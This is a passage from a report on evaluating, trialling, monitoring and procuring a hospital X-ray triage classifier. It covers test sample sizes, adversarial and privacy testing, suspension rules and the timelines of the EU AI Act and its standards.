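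The first three hazards lead to four minimums, three for sensitivity and one for false alarms. If the classifier is really four points better than each minimum, testing it on about 575 labelled scans per minimum gives it a 97.5% chance of passing each one and, assuming independent errors, about a 90% chance of passing all four. That requires 2,300 scans in total, or 230 hours of work if three radiologists each spend two minutes on every scan.

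Finding the scans is harder. The hospital gets 60 urgent scans a month from patients aged 80 or over, so it needs nearly ten months of its archive to find 575. If 30 scans a month show a collapsed lung without a drain, it needs 19 months for that group, and may have to borrow scans from other hospitals and check that their machines are similar. Staff will find urgent scans by searching old reports, which leaves out any finding that the original radiologist overlooked. Those scans are probably difficult for the classifier too, so the measured sensitivity will be somewhat too high.

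The noise test reuses the same scans, and a radiologist checks a sample of the altered copies to make sure the findings are still visible.

Manipulation requires a different kind of minimum. A strong attack with access to the weights fools almost any ordinary classifier, so a strict limit on the attack success rate would rule out nearly every product. The hospital could ask for adversarial training, but that might weaken privacy. Controlling the files is simpler. For example, each X-ray machine can sign its images digitally, and the system can reject any image whose signature doesn't match. The specialist then tries to get altered files past this check. They should also attack the model without the check, so that the hospital knows how much its protection depends on the signatures.

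For privacy, the specialist adapts the attack to the vendor's training method and reports the most exposed patients as well as the overall rate.

### Trial, monitoring and withdrawal

A classifier that passes enters a two-stage trial. In the first stage, the software scores every new scan for a month, but nobody sees the scores. This tests the connection to the scanners and the reading list without risk to patients. In the second, the software reorders the list only on randomly chosen days, as in the English trial. The hospital compares how long urgent scans wait for a report, including those the classifier missed. A second radiologist, who can't see the flags, rereads a random sample of unflagged scans from both kinds of day to check whether colleagues overlook more when the software reorders the list.

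The English trial gives reason to expect only a modest benefit. The hospital can test within a few months whether reports are faster, but testing whether diagnosis is earlier needs a longer study and perhaps more capacity for CT scans.

Vadlamani and colleagues treat monitoring as the statistical problem of estimating, from noisy and incomplete data, how likely it is that the system now violates a requirement. They point out that once a system is in use, correct answers may arrive late or never. The hospital eventually gets a label for every scan because a radiologist reads them all, though the flags may influence the reading.

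The classifier would miss about 36 of the month's 600 urgent scans if its true sensitivity were 94%, and about 60 if it were 90%. Suppose the hospital suspends it after any month with 54 or more misses. A classifier that stays at 94% has about a 0.2% chance per month of being suspended wrongly. One that drops to 90% has an 81% chance of being suspended in the first month.

The same approach works badly for small groups. To keep false alarms similarly rare for patients aged 80 or over, the hospital would have to set the alarm at 10 misses among the month's 60 urgent scans. If the share of urgent scans the model catches dropped to 90%, that alarm would go off in only 7% of months. The hospital can add up results over a year, but by then the problem may have delayed many older patients' reports. The hospital therefore has to rely mostly on the test before deployment to protect this group.

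Other events should trigger an immediate suspension, such as an unexplained change in the scores of the 50 fixed scans, an altered file that gets past the signature check, or a confirmed privacy leak. Suspension is easy here because the reading list returns to the order of arrival. It would be much harder for a hospital that had since dismissed radiologists, so the plan should require enough staff to work without the software.

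### Testing again after a change

After any change, the default is to repeat every test. Staff may skip a test only if they can explain, from how the system works, why the change can't affect its result.

| Change | Tests the hospital can reasonably skip |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor retrains the classifier | None |
| The hospital moves the cut-off | The privacy test on raw scores |
| The hospital buys a new X-ray machine | The privacy test, because the weights are the same |
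| The hospital replaces its reading-list software | Tests on stored scans, if the 50 fixed scans still get the same scores |

A vendor that sees the test scans through its API could train on them, which would inflate its next result. The purchase contract should forbid this, and the hospital should replace some of the scans before each test.

### Who could require such a plan

European Union law already requires developers of high-risk AI systems to address several properties. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, they must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page also lists attacks they must guard against, including adversarial examples, poisoned training data and breaches of confidentiality. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page requires systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", which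 is hard to show without tests after release.

But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level and sets no number. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks to help measure that level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and from August 2, 2028 to products already covered by certain EU product laws, including medical devices such as the hospital's classifier.

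The Commission wanted to take medical devices largely out of the Act, but Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Team-NB, an association of bodies that certify medical devices, expects a single assessment to cover both the Act and the device rules. This could still change, because a separate proposal described by Taylor Wessing would make the device rules the main framework.

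Even after August 2028, the Act may not cover the classifier that the hospital uses. If the vendor lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without new obligations unless it makes a "significant change" to the design, which brings the full duties. This gives vendors a reason to leave an old product unchanged, even when retraining would fix a known fault. The Omnibus's explanation of the rule doesn't settle whether retraining counts as a significant change.

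The Omnibus also extends to hospitals and other users of high-risk systems a limited right to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. That could help the hospital compare ethnic groups. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template for developers, by September 2, 2027.

Technical standards could make "appropriate" more definite. As iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it benefit from a presumption that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. Most of the relevant standards don't exist yet:

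| Subject | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026, publication listed for January 2027 |
| Bias, and quality of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy, and robustness | Separate projects begun in August 2026 |
| Testing of AI (an international series) | In development in July 2026 |

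Most of these entries come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The dates for the two drafts come from CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. DIN, the German standards body, lists the newest projects in its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

To save time, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation is favourable. They can then address comments from the consultation only in the next version, so the first version may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

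The European standards divide the subject much as the testing tools do, with separate documents for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and bias. A vendor could conceivably satisfy each with results from a different version of its model, unless the planned standard on conformity assessment prevents it. The accuracy standard will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so hospitals will probably still have to decide how many missed collapsed lungs are acceptable.

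The hospital can put the plan in its purchase contract now, including access for an outside specialist, notice of every new version and the right to suspend the software without penalty. A single hospital may have too little bargaining power to get the weights or the list of training patients from a large vendor. Hospitals that buy together would have more, and could share the cost of the specialist and pool their scans of rare conditions.
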